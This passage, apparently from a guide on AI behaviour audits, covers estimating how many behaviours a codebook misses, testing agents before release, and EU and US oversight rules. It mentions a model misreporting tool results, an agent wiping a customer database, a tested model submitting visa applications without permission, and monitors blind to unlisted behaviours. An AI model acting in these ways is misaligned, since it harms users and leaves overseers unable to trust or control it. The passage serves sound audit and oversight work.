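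| Misreported tool results | both coders marked 8 transcripts, one coder alone marked 12 | labels for rare behaviours are shaky |
| Planted transcripts | coders flagged 14 of 20 | coders overlook almost a third of new behaviours |

These results disagree mostly because they measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. For example, 7 is the estimated number of behaviours that both teams overlooked in the transcripts, while 12 is the estimate for behaviours that never came up in them. The total number missing could therefore be closer to 19 than to either figure.

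Some of the disagreement arises because the estimate of missing categories is fragile. A second coder's corrections to a few singletons can cut it by more than half.

The planted transcripts help estimate how many unlisted behaviours coders miss in the fresh sample. If coders catch 70% of them, the 3% observed becomes about 4% after correction, and the upper limit rises from 5% to about 7%. With only 20 planted transcripts, the true detection rate could be as low as 50%, which would put the upper limit near 10%.

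For a routine quality audit, missing mass is the figure that matters, and its threshold is 8% with the costs in the first row of the threshold table. The estimate of 4% and its upper limit of 7% are both below that, so the auditors can stop and the company can use the list. If the possible 10% bothers them, planting another 50 transcripts would narrow it with less work than reading several hundred more.

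They should still read the 12 fresh transcripts to check how severe the behaviours are before anyone signs off. If one shows the model giving out a customer's address, the company has a more serious problem than routine quality, whatever the missing mass is. Otherwise, they add the new behaviours to the list and give support staff a way to report any behaviour that isn't on it.

Suppose the same list is meant to support the release of an agent that can write to customers' databases. The two samples together had only a 0.8% chance of including the wiped database, so the figures in the table are little evidence that the agent won't wipe one. The company should not release the agent with that access on the basis of this list, even if the missing mass were 0.1%.

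A different kind of evidence would change the decision. The company can first reduce the possible loss, for instance by having the agent work on a copy that a person must approve. For each severe behaviour that anyone can name, the auditors can run tests meant to provoke it, with realistic permissions and long enough runs. They can check that these tests work by trying them on models with the behaviour planted in them. A second team with a different starting point may name more such behaviours. The company can then release the model to a small group, with a way to undo damage. If it can't cap the loss, and the tests miss planted behaviours of the same severity, it should wait.

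### A statement that fits the evidence

For the routine audit, the auditors could publish something like this, with invented details for the frame:

> We built a list of 40 behaviours from 400 random English conversations with the October 2026 chatbot, then checked it against 400 more. We excluded business accounts and agent tasks. Twelve of the second 400 (3%) showed an unlisted behaviour. Our coders caught 14 of 20 planted examples, so the true share is probably nearer 4% and could be 10%. At least 12 kinds of behaviour are probably missing. We could easily have missed any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, however severe. The list is suitable for monitoring routine quality until the model, its tools or its users change, but it is not evidence that the model is safe to release.

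If the report says "We reached saturation", most readers will take it to mean that nothing is left to find, which would be an overstatement. "No list can ever be complete" would be too vague, because it is true of every audit and wouldn't help a customer tell this one from an audit of 12 transcripts.

### When to reopen the list

A new model version makes the old counts obsolete, but the codebook is still a good starting point. The auditors should apply it to a fresh sample from the new version and look for transcripts that fit no entry, which could reveal behaviours like Calculator Hacking.

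New tools can change what a model does even when the model itself hasn't changed, and a new user population changes the sampling frame. Either change calls for a fresh sample before anyone relies on the list again.

Auditors should reopen the list immediately when an incident fits no category. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, a State Department spokesman said a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. A list built from chat transcripts would probably have no entry for such an incident. A list for agents might have a broad entry for using outside systems without permission, and the auditors would have to use their written rules to decide whether the incident fits it.

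They should then search the old transcripts for the same behaviour. If it was there, the coders overlooked it, and they should recheck the detection rate. If it wasn't, the frame or the sample size is the more likely problem, and recoding the old transcripts won't help much.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to update the safety report they give the EU's AI Office when a model's abilities, tools or uses change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. An incident with another company's similar model also counts, as does giving the model more computing power for each task, which auditors could easily forget. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish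 the update before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A fixed review date is a sensible addition to any audit, since users' habits change gradually and without notice.

### What the EU code requires

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

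Signatories list risks that could stem from the model, drawing on five broad types of risk, such as those to public health, and on what they know about similar models and past incidents. They then work out which of these are "systemic" (roughly, large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities). They must always include four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

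This is a list of risks, and its categories are much broader than those in a behaviour inventory. "Loss of control" alone covers deception, resistance to being changed and self-replication. Very few new behaviours would require a developer to add an entry to such a list, so it could look complete from the start.

The code's closest requirement to an inventory of behaviours is open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". It sets no rule for how much testing is enough. It describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but a team can spend 20 days finding the same six behaviours and no new ones. It mentions large samples and agreement between annotators only as examples of how a developer might show that its results are valid.

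Developers must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are meant to help the Office interpret the results, and it can ask for more. Five would be nearly useless as a check for unlisted behaviour, because even if none of them showed any, up to 45% of the rest could still contain some, at 95% confidence.

Another provision could do more for completeness by requiring developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the limits of their own assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out what a model can do. Developers could calculate part of it by correcting a missing mass for the share of planted behaviours that coders overlooked, though the code doesn't mention this method. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification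 would no longer hold.

The EU GPAI Code of Practice requires qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the provisions on who is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and giving assurance about risk. An assurance provider is supposed to judge whether the developer's processes are adequate, and could reasonably treat a list with large gaps as inadequate. But the code contains no test of completeness, such as a saturation rule or a limit on missing mass.

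### What the US commitments require

Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

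The deadlines came later, on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House announced that day that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

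Under the accord, the auditor has only to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor could test every monitor a company has and correctly report that they all work, while the model does something no monitor was built to detect. Neither the four layers nor the December deadlines include a test of whether the list of monitored behaviours is complete.

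The January standards could include a provision for reporting completeness, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Until standards do, an auditor who wants to report on completeness will probably have to get this written into the contract, along with access to random transcripts and permission to publish the result.
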